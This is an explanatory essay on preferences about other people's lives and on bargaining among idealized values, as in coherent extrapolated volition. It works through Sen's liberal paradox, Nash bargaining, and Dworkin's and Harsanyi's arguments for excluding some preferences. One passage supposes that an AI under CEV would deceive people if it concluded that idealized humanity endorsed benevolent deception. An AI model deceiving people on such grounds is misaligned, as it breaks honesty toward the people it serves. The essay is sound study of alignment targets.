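# External, meddlesome and sacred preferences in bargaining among idealized value systems

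## What are external, meddlesome and sacred preferences, and how can idealized values bargain?

An external preference is about how other people live or what they receive, while a personal preference is about one's own life, goods or experiences. The distinction comes from political philosophy, where it bears on which preferences a fair society should count. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposals would have a very capable AI act on a bargain among people's idealized values, meaning what each person would want with more knowledge, more time to weigh arguments and better self-understanding. Many of the preferences in such a bargain would be about other people, and some people would refuse to give theirs up whatever they were offered.

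Suppose two neighbours, Miriam and Tomas, will share a valley for a very long time, and an AI will carry out whatever plan they agree on. Miriam wants a house by the river with a garden, which is a personal preference. She also wants Tomas not to keep animals in cramped sheds, because the animals would suffer. This is a protective concern, meaning an external preference that someone, possibly a third party, not be harmed. Tomas plans to spend most of his days alone in a simulated world of effortless pleasure. The simulation contains no other minds and disturbs nobody, and Tomas is content with it. Miriam wants him to give it up anyway, because she thinks such a life is unworthy of a human being. This is a meddlesome preference, meaning an external preference about someone else's personal sphere that does not aim to protect anyone from harm. Miriam's ancestors are buried on a hill where Tomas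 would like to build. He offers her land, money and labour for it, but she says the hill is not for sale. She holds a sacred value, meaning one that its holder believes nobody may trade for ordinary goods such as money. Some psychologists call this a "protected value", and experiments have tested how firm such refusals are.

A demand's type depends on the reason behind it. If noise from the simulation's machinery kept Miriam awake all night, her demand that Tomas switch it off would express a personal preference. If she believed that the simulation was destroying his memory, the same demand would express a protective concern. The science blog Mapping Ignorance uses "meddlesome" more broadly, for strong preferences about what others do, without excluding those that aim to prevent harm. Whether a value is sacred depends on the terms on which a person will trade it, not on whom it is about,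 so Miriam could hold her concern for the animals as a sacred value too.

The last two terms, spite and envy, describe hostile attitudes. Tomas would show spite if he wanted Miriam's garden to fail simply because she wants it to thrive. If he did not care about the garden but threatened to ruin it to win a concession, that would be a bargaining tactic, not spite. He would show envy if he were worse off by his own standards because her plot was larger than his.

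The terms "personal" and "external" go back to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In an example from The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference*, my wish to be rich is personal and my wish that another person be poor is external. The entry adds that critics doubt whether anyone can draw the line clearly. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from political ones, about how a community should distribute its goods and opportunities to others, and impersonal ones, about things other than anyone's life or situation, such as the advance of science or the survival of beauty that one will never see. He allowed that the types might overlap and that some preferences would fit none of them. Miriam's preference about the burial ground is one such case. It is impersonal because she is attached to a place, yet honouring it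 means that Tomas may not build there.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for having an AI act on idealized values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with an example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A gives Fred what he asked for but not what he wanted. CEV applies the same idea to humanity. The AI would model individual minds, estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wish to be, and act where the answers agree. The model would also include how people influence one another, since nobody matures in isolation.

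Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky and others last revised in 2023, sets out three directions of extrapolation for an individual:

- more knowledge of facts and of what actions would lead to;
- consideration of more arguments, with a better sense of which are valid;
- greater knowledge of oneself and, to some degree, more self-control.

The same page bases the extrapolation on all living humans, including young children and members of tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and any minds elsewhere in the universe. The reasoning is partly political, because "everyone now alive" is a simple rule that people could agree on before they know the results. It also assumes that people's concern for those left out can protect them. If nearly everyone would come to care about animals after reflection, the extrapolated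 wishes would protect animals without giving them a vote. A commenter on the page doubted that the rule is so natural, since others could argue for weighting people by their present influence or for counting future generations.

Extrapolated wishes may still disagree. In Yudkowsky's 2004 text on CEV, majority vote would not settle every disagreement, since a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing an outcome would take less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular one, and the AI would leave options open where humanity's course was unpredictable. Yudkowsky revised this view within the same document, coming to regard the rules about degrees of agreement as features of a society that people might later choose. He was wary of fixing them at the start because a system that requires compromise makes compromise hard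 to get rid of.

Arbital illustrates the same general idea with everyday cases. If people agree that they do not want a runaway machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If a helper can bring only one kind of juice for two people, it should look for a kind that both like. Failing that, it should look for a kind that one likes and the other does not much mind, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide whose preference wins.

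### What idealization leaves in place

Extrapolation would remove some preferences about other people. In an example on Arbital, somebody campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes that the motive is goodwill. If the campaigner saw a printout of their own emotions, they would discover bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change their mind. In an earlier example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

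Both results depend on what else the person values. Fred loses his wish because he already wants to be rid of his hatred. If he approved of it, he would have no such reason to change. Knowledge and reflection correct mistakes, but a preference about others need not rest on a mistake. Miriam could understand the simulation perfectly, accept that Tomas is happy in it, and still think he is wasting his life. Her concern for the animals might even grow as she learned more about what they feel.

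In 2004, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to care about being kind. The other 80% might accept a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but he based this on intuition and called his own reasoning worthless. In a later version on Arbital, 90% of humanity, properly extrapolated, would approve of keeping artificial people as slaves, while the rest would object in horror. These thought experiments show that a correct extrapolation could leave one group's concern to protect others in conflict with another group's firm desire. They provide no estimate of how often hostile or indifferent wishes would survive.

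Some recent work is more sceptical about agreement at the end of reflection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that the moralities of different cultures rest on a shared human core, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) would keep some requirements fixed regardless of what idealized people wanted. For example, an AI under CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, whereas an AI bound by the paper's fixed "floor" of honesty would not. Nobody has yet found a way to observe disagreement among idealized people, so none of this work measures it, but a procedure that works only if they agree would be fragile.

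### From disagreement to bargaining

Leaving people alone works for pizza toppings, because each person can eat a different one, but it doesn't settle whether Tomas builds on the hill. If an AI stands aside, whoever acts first decides. Greater wealth helps only partly. The commenter on Arbital who questioned its limit to living people granted that far more resources would ease conflict among people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about the wider world, and these compete because fulfilling any of them uses resources.

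A majority vote would settle such conflicts, but it gives the losing side nothing, even if they care more about the issue. Bargaining lets people give way on what they care about less in return for what they care about more. It may also help prevent rivalry, since *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that parties who cannot agree on the values of a jointly owned AI may build separate, competing systems, and that they are more likely to cooperate if bargaining is easy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider approaches based on bargaining and social contracts more politically workable than adding up everyone's preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) already applies the idea on a small scale, with a prompt that has a language model list the people a decision affects, imagine them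 all present, and simulate the agreement they would reach under ideal conditions.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that at least one party prefers and no party opposes. The *disagreement point* is the outcome the parties can expect if they reach no bargain, and each party measures its gains relative to it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adapts the basic bargaining model to cooperation among distant agents. In the basic model, bargaining fails completely unless everyone accepts a proposal. This leaves out deals among only some of the parties, which is a significant simplification when there are billions of them.

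Many bargains may improve on the disagreement point, so the parties need a way to choose among them. The *Nash solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the bargain that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ measure how well two parties do under a bargain, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ how well they do without one, it maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

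Suppose two self-interested parties must divide 100 hectares of equally good land. Each cares only about its own hectares, values every hectare the same, and gets nothing if they fail to agree. If the first party receives *x* hectares, the product of their gains is *x* × (100 − *x*). A 90/10 split gives 900, a 60/40 split gives 2,400, and an equal split gives the maximum, 2,500. The equal result depends on the equal starting position. If the first party would hold 20 hectares even without a deal, the product becomes (*x* − 20) × (100 − *x*), which is largest when the first party receives 60 hectares and the second 40, so that each gains 40 over its disagreement point. The method does not require comparing the strength of two people's feelings, because doubling the value one party assigns to every outcome doubles every product and leaves the best division unchanged.

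Another approach is the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009 on the blog Overcoming Bias as a way for one person to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates trade support across issues. They negotiate as if a randomly drawn vote would decide, so that an option with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of winning, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Negotiating this way keeps a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. Arbital applies the model to people, so that a minority who care intensely about animals could spend much of their influence on protecting them. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* calls the parliamentary approach extremely underspecified and uses a version of the Nash solution instead,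 while *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* specifies it with a voting rule based on proportional chances. Yudkowsky has since rejected the random-vote baseline for CEV because it gives too much power to people who sincerely want to harm others.

Like standard illustrations of bargaining, the land example assumes that each party cares only about its own share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a related distinction between "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, and all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social judgments. They note that economist John Harsanyi's classic theorem for adding up preferences applies most intuitively to welfare preferences. Miriam's wishes are largely all-things-considered preferences. If one hectare of the valley lies idle, giving it to Tomas looks like a Pareto improvement, since Miriam loses no land. But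 if he would put his simulation there, she opposes the transfer. If he would plant an orchard that she is glad to see exist, she gains from it without receiving anything.

Her disagreement point also changes, because it depends on the sheds Tomas would build and the hill he would dig up if talks failed, as well as on the land she would hold. Much of what she gains from a bargain may therefore be things Tomas agrees not to do. The hill is also a problem because the Nash solution needs a number for it on the same scale as the house and the garden. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that representing preferences by a single number neglects the possibility that some values have no common measure, and Miriam says hers have none.

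## Why can personal choice conflict with what everyone prefers?

Miriam's refusal to trade the hill is an obstacle to a bargain. Preferences about other people cause a different problem, even if everybody is willing to trade. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no procedure can follow both of two plausible rules for every set of preferences that people might have. The first rule is that people decide their own personal affairs, and the second is that no outcome wins if everybody prefers another available one.

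### Sen's theorem

The proof belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to get from many people's preferences to one decision. A *social state* is a complete description of a society, down to the colour of each person's bedroom walls. Each person ranks all the social states, and a procedure takes these rankings and picks from whatever states are available. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked whether any procedure could meet three conditions, which the economist Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, restates in this form:

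- *Unrestricted preferences*: the procedure gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers one state to another, the procedure never picks the less preferred state while the other is available.
- *Minimal liberty*: at least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of states. A person who is decisive over a pair can rule out whichever of the two they like less, as long as the other is available.

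Weak Pareto is weaker than a ban on passing up Pareto improvements, because it applies only when every person gains. Minimal liberty is also a weak condition. Sen had in mind choices such as whether to have pink or white walls, or whether to sleep on one's back or belly. He required only that two people each have one such protected choice, even if nobody else has any.

A single set of rankings that leaves the procedure nothing to pick is enough to prove that the conditions conflict. Sen's example uses one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that was the subject of an obscenity trial in London in 1960. Two people, Prude and Lewd, rank three states.

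| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would like the book to stay shut, but he would sooner suffer through it himself than let it loose on Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's having to read it even more. The contradiction takes three steps:

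1. Prude is decisive between reading the book himself and leaving it unread. He prefers to leave it unread, so "Prude reads it" is out.
2. Lewd is decisive between reading the book himself and leaving it unread. He prefers to read it, so "nobody reads it" is out.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". Weak Pareto therefore rules out "Lewd reads it".

No state remains, because the ranking is a circle in which nobody reading beats Prude reading, Prude reading beats Lewd reading, and Lewd reading beats nobody reading.

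In this example the two protected pairs share a state, but the theorem also covers the other cases. If two people are decisive over the same pair, a conflict arises whenever they disagree about it. For pairs with no state in common, suppose Ann is decisive over *x* and *y*, and Bob over *z* and *w*. From best to worst, Ann ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and Bob ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Ann's right rules out *y*, and Bob's rules out *w*. Both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so weak Pareto rules out *x* and *z*.

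The conflict comes from external preferences. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about what they themselves read, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would want anything else. The theorem uses only the order in which people rank the states, not their reasons. In Suzumura's version, Prude fears how Lewd might behave after reading the book. The same cycle arises whether Prude's preference is protective, because he fears for Lewd's possible victims, or meddlesome, because he merely finds Lewd's enjoyment distasteful.

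Impossibility results are common in this field. Kenneth Arrow, who gave social choice theory its modern form in 1951, had already proved that a handful of mild conditions rule out every procedure except dictatorship. Sen's 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, gives a reason to expect such results. The designer of a procedure adds requirements to eliminate rival procedures, hoping to stop when exactly one is left, but one requirement too many eliminates that one as well. The 1970 theorem is troubling because it requires so little. It does not need Arrow's condition that a choice between two states must depend only on how people rank those two.

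### When personal rights conflict with each other

If Tomas may choose pink walls over white when his neighbours' walls are yellow, it would be odd to take that choice away when the neighbours repaint theirs blue. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard considered rights that make each person decisive over *every* pair of states that differ only in that person's own affairs. He found that these rights can contradict one another even without the Pareto condition.

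In his example, two people each choose a white or a blue shirt. One is a conformist who wants the shirts to match, and the other wants them to differ.

| Conformist's shirt | Nonconformist's shirt | Who rules this state out |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | The nonconformist, who prefers to switch to blue |
| White | Blue | The conformist, who prefers to switch to blue |
| Blue | Blue | The nonconformist, who prefers to switch to white |
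| Blue | White | The conformist, who prefers to switch to white |

Again, every state is ruled out. Each person's rights cover two sides of a square of four states, so together the rights form a closed loop. Gibbard and Michael Farrell established that rights can always coexist if no such loop runs through different people's protected pairs. Prude's and Lewd's rights form no loop, so Sen needed the Pareto condition to complete one.

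Gibbard then tried protecting a choice only if the person prefers it whatever the others do. This resolves the shirt example, because the conformist's favourite colour depends on what the other person wears. But it does not remove the conflict with weak Pareto. Suppose Ann likes white bedroom walls and Bob likes yellow ones, whatever colour the other has. Each also wants the other to share their taste, and cares more about the other's walls than about their own. If each chooses the colour of their own room, Ann paints hers white and Bob paints his yellow. Both would prefer Ann's room to be yellow and Bob's white, because each would then have their favourite colour on the walls they care about more.

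Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights. In his system, a person waives a right if using it could lead, through other people's rights or a unanimous preference, to an outcome they like no better than the one they used it to avoid. Prude could refuse to read the book, but Lewd would then read it, which Prude likes even less, so Prude waives his right. Lewd has no comparable reason to waive his. Lewd's right rules out "nobody reads it", and their shared preference for Prude reading it over Lewd reading it rules out "Lewd reads it", so Prude reads the book.

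A procedure with waivable rights can therefore satisfy weak Pareto for all rankings by giving up personal choice only where the two conflict. In the example of the walls, it gives Ann a yellow room and Bob a white one, a result Suzumura found hard to accept. Jerry Kelly, another social choice theorist, thought that people should waive a right only if using it could leave them worse off, and not when they would merely gain nothing. Suzumura proved that this small, seemingly sensible change brings back the conflict among rights, even without the Pareto condition. Under either version, people must foresee whole chains of responses before deciding whether to insist on a right.

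### Blau's definition of meddling

In 1975 Julian Blau precisely described what is unusual about people like Prude and Lewd. Rankings don't measure how strongly someone feels, but they allow some comparisons. If a person ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, their preference for *x* over *z* is stronger than their preference for *x* over *y*, because it also covers the gap between *y* and *z*. Blau calls a person meddlesome if their preference over their own protected pair is weaker, in this sense, than their opposition to someone else's preference over that other person's pair.

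Prude fits the definition. His preference for no one reading the book over reading it himself separates only his first and second choices, but his preference for no one reading it over Lewd reading it separates his first and last. Lewd fits it too. His preference for reading the book himself over no one reading it separates his second and last choices, but his preference for Prude reading it over no one reading it separates his first and last. This definition is narrower than the earlier one of a meddlesome preference, since it concerns the relative strength of two preferences. It also doesn't depend on motives, so a person with a strong protective concern could count as a meddler.

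Ruling out Blau's meddlers solves the problem when there are two people with one protected pair each. For a cycle to arise, Ann must prefer *x* to *y* and share the unanimous preferences for *w* over *x* and *y* over *z*. She must therefore rank the states *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, so the gap between *x* and *y* lies inside the gap between *w* and *z*. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so a cycle arises only if both are meddlers. If either person cares enough about their own affairs to fall outside the definition, at least one state remains available to choose.

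The solution does not extend to three people. Let Ann, Bob and Cleo each decide one personal matter. Ann prefers *a* to *a*′, Bob prefers *b* to *b*′, and Cleo prefers *c* to *c*′. They rank the six states as follows, from best to worst:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | *c*′ | *a* | *b*′ | *c* | *a*′ | *b* |
| Bob | *a*′ | *b* | *c*′ | *a* | *b*′ | *c* |
| Cleo | *b*′ | *c* | *a*′ | *b* | *c*′ | *a* |

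Their rights rule out *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′. All three people prefer *a*′ to *b*, *b*′ to *c* and *c*′ to *a*, so weak Pareto rules out the rest. Yet none of them is a meddler by Blau's definition. Each person's preference about their own affairs spans second to fifth place in their ranking, while their opposition to the other two spans first to fourth and third to sixth. Neither of those spans contains the one from second to fifth. In a larger group, many moderate preferences about others can together create the conflict that took two strong ones in the case of Prude and Lewd.

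Excluding certain rankings also gives up the condition of unrestricted preferences. That is harmless if people never have such rankings, but a procedure for idealized values has to handle whatever rankings remain after reflection. Other ideas of liberty face similar limits. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which a free person is not subject to anyone's arbitrary power. The paper finds this account formally very similar to Sen's condition and open to the same paradox, and argues that restricting the allowed preferences is not an easy way to avoid it.

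### Choosing not to have a preference counted

Sen's own proposal, from 1976, leaves people's preferences as they are but changes which ones count under the unanimity rule. Someone may prefer *x* to *y* but not want that preference to count, because the matter is another person's business. Sen's conditional Pareto rule applies only when everyone prefers one state to another *and* wants that preference to count.

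In Suzumura's formal version, a *liberal* claims only those preferences that fit with what others want in their own protected spheres. In their own spheres, Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, and Prude would rather leave it unread than read it. These preferences combine into a single order, from best to worst: Lewd reads, nobody reads, Prude reads. If Prude is a liberal, he keeps only the parts of his ranking that agree with this order. He keeps his preference for nobody reading the book over reading it himself, but drops his preference for either of those outcomes over Lewd reading it. No unanimous preference then counts against "Lewd reads", so Lewd gets the book. The outcome is the same if only Lewd is a liberal, because he then drops his wish to make Prude read.

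One liberal is enough to prevent the conflict, because unanimity requires everyone. Liberals also keep all their preferences about their own protected spheres. But there may be no liberals. Prude might believe that keeping the book from Lewd matters far more than minding his own business, and then the original cycle returns. In Ann and Bob's four-state example, the result also depends on which of them is the liberal and on how the procedure fills the gaps in the combined order, so *x* can win, *z* can win, or both can survive. Econlib, an economics site, quotes Sen's view that the eventual guarantee of individual freedom lies in people developing values that respect one another's privacy and personal choices, not in mechanisms of collective choice. This implies that the mechanism relies on values it cannot supply.

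Suzumura also considered limiting the rights themselves by comparing how well off different people are. A person may not use a right to replace one state with another if the original state is at least as good for whoever is worst off. A result compatible with weak Pareto then always exists. Suppose Lewd would be worse off than Prude in all three states. The scheme overrides Prude's refusal, and Prude has to read the book. If Prude would instead be worse off in all three, the scheme overrides Lewd's wish to read, and nobody reads the book. The worse-off man gets his first choice in each case, even though that choice is partly about the other man's reading. The scheme also requires comparisons of well-being between people, which the Nash solution avoids.

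### Contracts to swap rights

A long libertarian tradition holds that people may bargain away their rights as they see fit. On this view, Prude and Lewd could solve their problem with a contract. Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed that they exchange rights. Lewd would decide whether Prude reads the book or no one does, and Prude would decide whether Lewd reads it or no one does. Lewd then chooses to have Prude read it, and Prude chooses to keep it from Lewd. The outcome is "Prude reads it", which both men prefer to "Lewd reads it", so it satisfies weak Pareto.

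Suzumura raised two objections to letting people exchange rights. The first is that after the swap, Prude controls Lewd's reading according to Prude's tastes, which a liberal would regard as paternalism. The second is that the formal rule for exchanges can fail when there are more states. In an example with five states, two people trade states from their protected pairs, and the new pairs form a closed loop, although the original pairs did not. A voluntary exchange can therefore create the kind of conflict that Gibbard found.

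There is a practical difficulty as well, and it is easiest to see if each man has a copy of the book. In Suzumura's version, they rank the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Neither reads | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Both read |
| Lewd | Both read | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Neither reads |

Prude prefers not to read the book and Lewd prefers to read it, whatever the other does. If both act on these preferences, only Lewd reads it, though both would prefer that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that both like less than another possible one. A contract could commit Prude to reading and Lewd to abstaining, but after signing it each would have a reason to break it, because Prude would still prefer not to read and Lewd would still prefer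 to. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to watch what both men do in private.

Better prediction might help. Suzumura applied Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which players choose policies for responding to one another's predicted choices. He found that the outcome both players prefer can be stable here, but so can the outcome in which only Lewd reads, so prediction alone does not guarantee the better one. A version of the matching game has no solution under this method.

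In an essay for Econlib, Pedro Schwartz suggests a simpler contract. If Lewd owns the only copy of the book, he can sell it to Prude, who gets his favourite outcome by locking it away. This deal is much easier to enforce than a promise to read, and many real disputes may end this way. But it requires a price that Lewd would accept and Prude could pay, which the theorem does not guarantee. Ownership alone does not remove the conflict either, since both men may still prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, whoever owns it.

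### Rights as limits on the options

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights should limit which options are socially ranked, and that Sen was wrong to build them into the ranking itself. If Nozick has a right to live in Massachusetts or New York and chooses Massachusetts, states in which he lives in New York are excluded from the ranking. Each person's exercise of their rights fixes some features of the world, and a collective procedure chooses among the remaining options. In the case of the single book, Prude declines to read it and Lewd accepts. Their choices leave nothing for the collective procedure to decide, even though both prefer the opposite arrangement.

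A 1992 paper by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura develops this idea with *game forms*. A game form lists the players, the moves each may make, and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not what the players want. A player has a right when they are free to make any permitted move and others refrain from forbidden ones. If Tomas invites Miriam to a party, for example, she may come or stay at home. She may not force her way in at gunpoint, and others may not harass her for staying at home.

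This account fits everyday ideas about rights better than Sen's does. In the shirt example, suppose neither person knows what the other will wear. The conformist's worst result is wearing white while the other wears blue, so a cautious conformist picks blue. The nonconformist's worst result is both wearing blue, so a cautious nonconformist picks white. They end up in blue and white, although the conformist would rather have worn white too. If the conformist is decisive between those two states in Sen's sense, this outcome violates the conformist's right. Yet both people chose freely, and most observers would say the conformist guessed wrong and nobody violated anyone's rights. Gibbard's conflict among rights also disappears with game forms, because every combination of permitted moves has an outcome.

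Game forms can also represent rights that do not depend on what their holder wants. A state that executes a man for his religion violates his right even if he wants to be a martyr. Some rights involve no move by their holder. A Hindu may have a right to cremation after death, and someone else must act on the choice the dead person would have made. An AI that acted on people's idealized values would be in a similar position for a much wider range of choices.

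But Sen's conflict remains. When Prude and Lewd each have a copy and may do as they like with it, both fully exercise their rights and reach an outcome even though both prefer a different one. The 1992 paper predicted that the conflict would persist under virtually every plausible concept of rights. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since shown that it can also arise when people describe and understand the same events differently.

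*Rights and Social Choice* (1987) argues that Sen's theorem fails to establish a conflict between liberty and the Pareto principle, and attributes the apparent paradox to excessive demands on the procedure or to an unacceptable account of rights. The objection has some force against Sen's idea of decisiveness, as the shirts show. But the game with two copies does not depend on that idea or on any social ranking. It requires only two people who choose freely and who both prefer another result to the one they produce. A defender of rights can reply, with Nozick, that unanimous preferences have no authority over personal matters. This position is coherent, but it gives up the Pareto guarantee.

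### What this means for a bargain

Suppose that the valley has enough power for one simulator. Miriam would like nobody to use it, but she would sooner enter it herself than see Tomas waste his life there. Tomas would like to use it, but he would be even happier if Miriam did, since he is sure that it would cure her of her prejudice. If talks fail, Tomas will use it. Suppose each of them scores the outcomes as follows:

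| | Miriam's score | Tomas's score | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam uses it | 4 | 10 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Tomas uses it (disagreement point) | 0 | 4 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Nobody uses it | 10 | 0 | Tomas refuses |

The Nash solution puts Miriam in the simulator, and no lottery among the three outcomes gives a larger product. Miriam then lives a life that she considers unworthy of a human being, while Tomas has to stay out of the simulator he loves. A powerful AI could enforce this contract, which Prude and Lewd could not do, but only by holding Miriam and Tomas to it in the most private part of their lives. And if the bargain is among idealized values, the actual Miriam may never have agreed to anything, because the AI relied on working out that a better-informed version of her would have agreed.

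A designer could avoid this by excluding the simulator from the bargaining, so that each person decides alone whether to enter it when it is free. Tomas would then use it, and the procedure would pass up a change that both he and Miriam want. The procedure could instead ignore what Miriam and Tomas want for each other. Tomas would use the simulator, Miriam would stay out, and this outcome would not conflict with any preference that still counted. But a procedure that counts all preferences cannot guarantee both protected personal choice and every unanimous improvement. Leaving some preferences out requires a moral argument for ignoring what Miriam sincerely wants.

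## Should preferences about other people's lives count at all?

The best-known argument for leaving out preferences about other people's lives comes from Dworkin, who was trying to repair utilitarianism. In the version he discussed, a society should maximize the total satisfaction of its members' preferences. Dworkin thought much of this theory's appeal lies in treating everyone's wishes equally. He argued that it loses that appeal if it also counts what people want for others, because your chance of getting what you want then depends partly on how much your neighbours respect or like you.

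### The double-counting argument

Dworkin gave the example of a choice between a theatre and a swimming pool. Suppose a town of 100 people can afford only one. For their own use, 45 people want the theatre and 40 want the pool. The other 15 would use neither, but they favour the pool because they admire swimmers. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 if the town counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if it also counts the preferences of those 15. Each swimmer's preference then counts as almost 1.4 (55 divided by 40), while each theatregoer's counts as one. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

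Dworkin also considered racial exclusion. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes Black students because the policy improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. Dworkin's rule would count only the personal preference, but a ballot can't separate the two. He therefore defended certain rights, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, as protection against majority decisions whose outcome external preferences had probably changed.

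H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin's charge of double counting in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; reprinted in Nino, *Rights*, 1992). In the town, each of the 15 admirers has one vote like everybody else, so nobody counts twice. Hart suggested that ignoring their votes would undercount them and so deny them equal concern. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, finds the charge question-begging, since a vote for someone else's pool looks like an extra vote only to people who have already decided that it should not count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

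Hart also doubted that utilitarianism treats people as equals. It gives equal weight to equal pleasures, whoever has them, but values people only as the places where pleasures occur. It may therefore "license the grossest form of inequality" if that raises the total. Dworkin's exclusion does not solve this, because the personal convenience of a large majority could still outweigh the vital interests of a few.

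In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), Dworkin restated the argument in a form that does not depend on counting votes. He imagined a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences fulfilled simply because they are Jews. Utilitarians must hold that the Nazi is wrong, because their most basic claim is that everyone's preferences weigh the same. Utilitarian officials who adjusted policy to please him would therefore be acting on a theory they must consider false.

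As Chang points out, this is not quite a contradiction. A utilitarian can argue against a political view and still think that satisfying the people who hold it does some good. But such a utilitarian acts on opinions about justice partly because they are popular. Dworkin's argument also extends beyond Nazis, because it requires the utilitarian to ignore every preference that comes from a rival moral theory, even an egalitarian one.

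The argument is weaker against a bargain, which people with opposed moral theories can accept because it does not require them to settle which theory is true. But a bargain among everyone alive rests on the assumption that each person is entitled to a place in it. A demand to give some people a smaller say contradicts that assumption, while Miriam's wish to close the animal sheds does not.

### Malice and benevolence

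The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. He too wanted to add up preferences, but only a person's "true" ones, which are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. These are close to idealized values. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, so he evidently did not rely on better information and reasoning to remove every hostile wish.

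Harsanyi excluded hostile preferences because he thought our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill. My goodwill towards you may oblige me to help you, but not to help you hurt a third person out of sheer ill will. A sadist still belongs to the moral community, and his needs for food and shelter count like anyone's, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

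A utilitarian might answer that exclusion is unnecessary because the victims' suffering will outweigh the sadist's pleasure anyway. The philosopher R. M. Hare held this view, calling it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that many weak preferences can together outweigh a few intense ones. If expelling a minority takes 1,000 units of satisfaction from each of its members and gives each bigot 1 unit, the expulsion raises total satisfaction once there are more than 1,000 bigots for every victim. Counting bigoted preferences at a tenth of their strength only raises the threshold to 10,000. Chang therefore favours excluding such preferences completely. In a bargain, the minority could refuse to leave, but refusing would protect it only if it could expect to be safe without a deal.

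Judging preferences seems odd in a method meant to respect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The political theorist Robert Goodin called the practice of judging preferences "laundering preferences" and defended it on grounds that he thought a believer in satisfying preferences could accept. One is that information about why people want something is still information about their preferences, so using it does not require an outside standard. Another is that the decision to add up preferences already affects which ones can count. If a society consults everyone because everyone's wants matter, it has a reason not to act on the wish that somebody's wants should not matter.

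Much depends on whether these reasons also exclude kind preferences. The 15 admirers in the town bear the theatregoers no ill will, but their admiration leaves the theatregoers without a theatre. Chang describes a white man who is glad when Black people succeed but gladder when white people do. He is not malicious, and he may hold no political theory, but policies that followed his sympathies would still favour white people. When people compete for the same thing, favouring one of them has much the same effect as disfavouring the others.

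The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, to avoid "double or rather multiple counting". Suppose a clinic has one dose of a medicine, which would benefit Ann by 10 and Ben by 12. Ann has five friends, each of whom would gain 1 from her recovery, and Ben has none. If the friends' gains count, Ann's total is 15 and she gets the dose. Ben loses because he is less popular, which is what Dworkin objected to.

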